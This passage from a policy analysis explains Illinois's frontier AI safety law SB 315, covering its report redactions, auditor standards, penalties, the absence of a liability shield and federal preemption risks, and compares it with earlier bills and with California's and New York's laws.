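SB 315 gives the state less access to the report, though, than SB 3261 would have. SB 3261 would have let the attorney general inspect the unredacted report on request. SB 315 gives the attorney general and the emergency agency access "with redactions", so the developer can withhold trade secrets and security details even from them. Another section exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests the drafters expected the state to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general could probably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to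 sue.

SB 315 also changed the auditor's task. Under SB 3261, the auditor would have listed every breach of the developer's plan and every promise too vague to check, whereas SB 315 requires the auditor to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". In the earlier audit example, a company tested one of its four models six days after release and skipped another because its plan did not make clear whether an updated model was "new". The late test is probably a material deviation, though the company could argue that it was minor. SB 315 does not require the auditor to report the unclear promise, so the company has less reason to fix it.

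SB 315 adds a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The assessment could reveal, for instance, that the head of safety has no authority to delay a release.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged its main limit at the signing. Wisor told Dougherty that if a company promises four steps and takes all four, the auditor will confirm it, but the model may still be risky to release. As a next step, Wisor wanted outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release.

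### Penalties and the missing shield

Under SB 315, a large developer faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework, skips the audit, misleads the public about its risks, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The higher maximum for repeat violations makes the deterrent somewhat stronger. In the earlier example, a developer could save $20 million a year by breaking its promise to take a precaution. Making that unprofitable would have taken more than 20 violations under SB 3261, each with the maximum penalty, but would take eight in the first year under SB 315. The penalty is still a weak deterrent unless courts are willing to count a broken promise as many violations.

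SB 315 contains no part of SB 3444's liability shield. Under Section 30, the act's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The families of people killed in an attack could sue a developer for negligence whether the attack killed 99 people or 100, and whether or not the developer had followed its framework.

This is also better for victims than SB 3261, which left existing claims alone but did not say so. That omission might have let a developer's lawyers argue that the bill limited those claims. A developer can still show a jury a clean audit as evidence that it was careful. Victims can reply that the auditor never judged whether the framework was adequate, and they can use any published finding that the company broke a promise against it. Anthropic had objected to SB 3444 because of its liability shield, so it got what it wanted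 on liability.

SB 3444 would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it. Under SB 315, a developer can instead comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the emergency agency has approved. The agency may approve only federal documents that require incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those SB 315 requires. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also violates SB 315.

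### Audit rules in California and New York

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. It calls the mandatory audit the most notable difference. Illinois also went further by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot pass its own rules.

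California's law has no mandatory outside audit. Accounts of New York's law differ. Dougherty reported that it requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats the audit as a feature that Illinois added, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that New York's audit rule was dropped in negotiations before the final version. The law firm's comparison is more reliable because it uses New York's amended text, while Dougherty may have been describing an earlier version. On either account, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit every year.

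Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the three enacted laws, as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. Illinois legislators hope the existing laws will be enough to influence companies everywhere. According to Dougherty, they estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market.

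### What happens in 2027, and the pressure from Washington

The act had not taken effect by early December 2026. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the emergency agency and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement must name the company's main owners and three people the agency can contact. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a full year that comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

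The agency has to create the filing process and a way for developers and the public to report incidents. Fees paid by developers will cover the program's costs, so it does not depend entirely on the state budget.

The act's future may depend more on Congress than on the agency. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump warned states against regulating AI about six months before Illinois acted. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI, which endorsed SB 315 in May, published a plan on June 2 to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating separately. The yearly audit might apply nationwide if Congress adopted that plan in full, but if Congress overrode state laws without copying the audit, the Illinois requirement could disappear before any auditor finished a report.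 The act's condition that federal rules include audits would not prevent this, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one.
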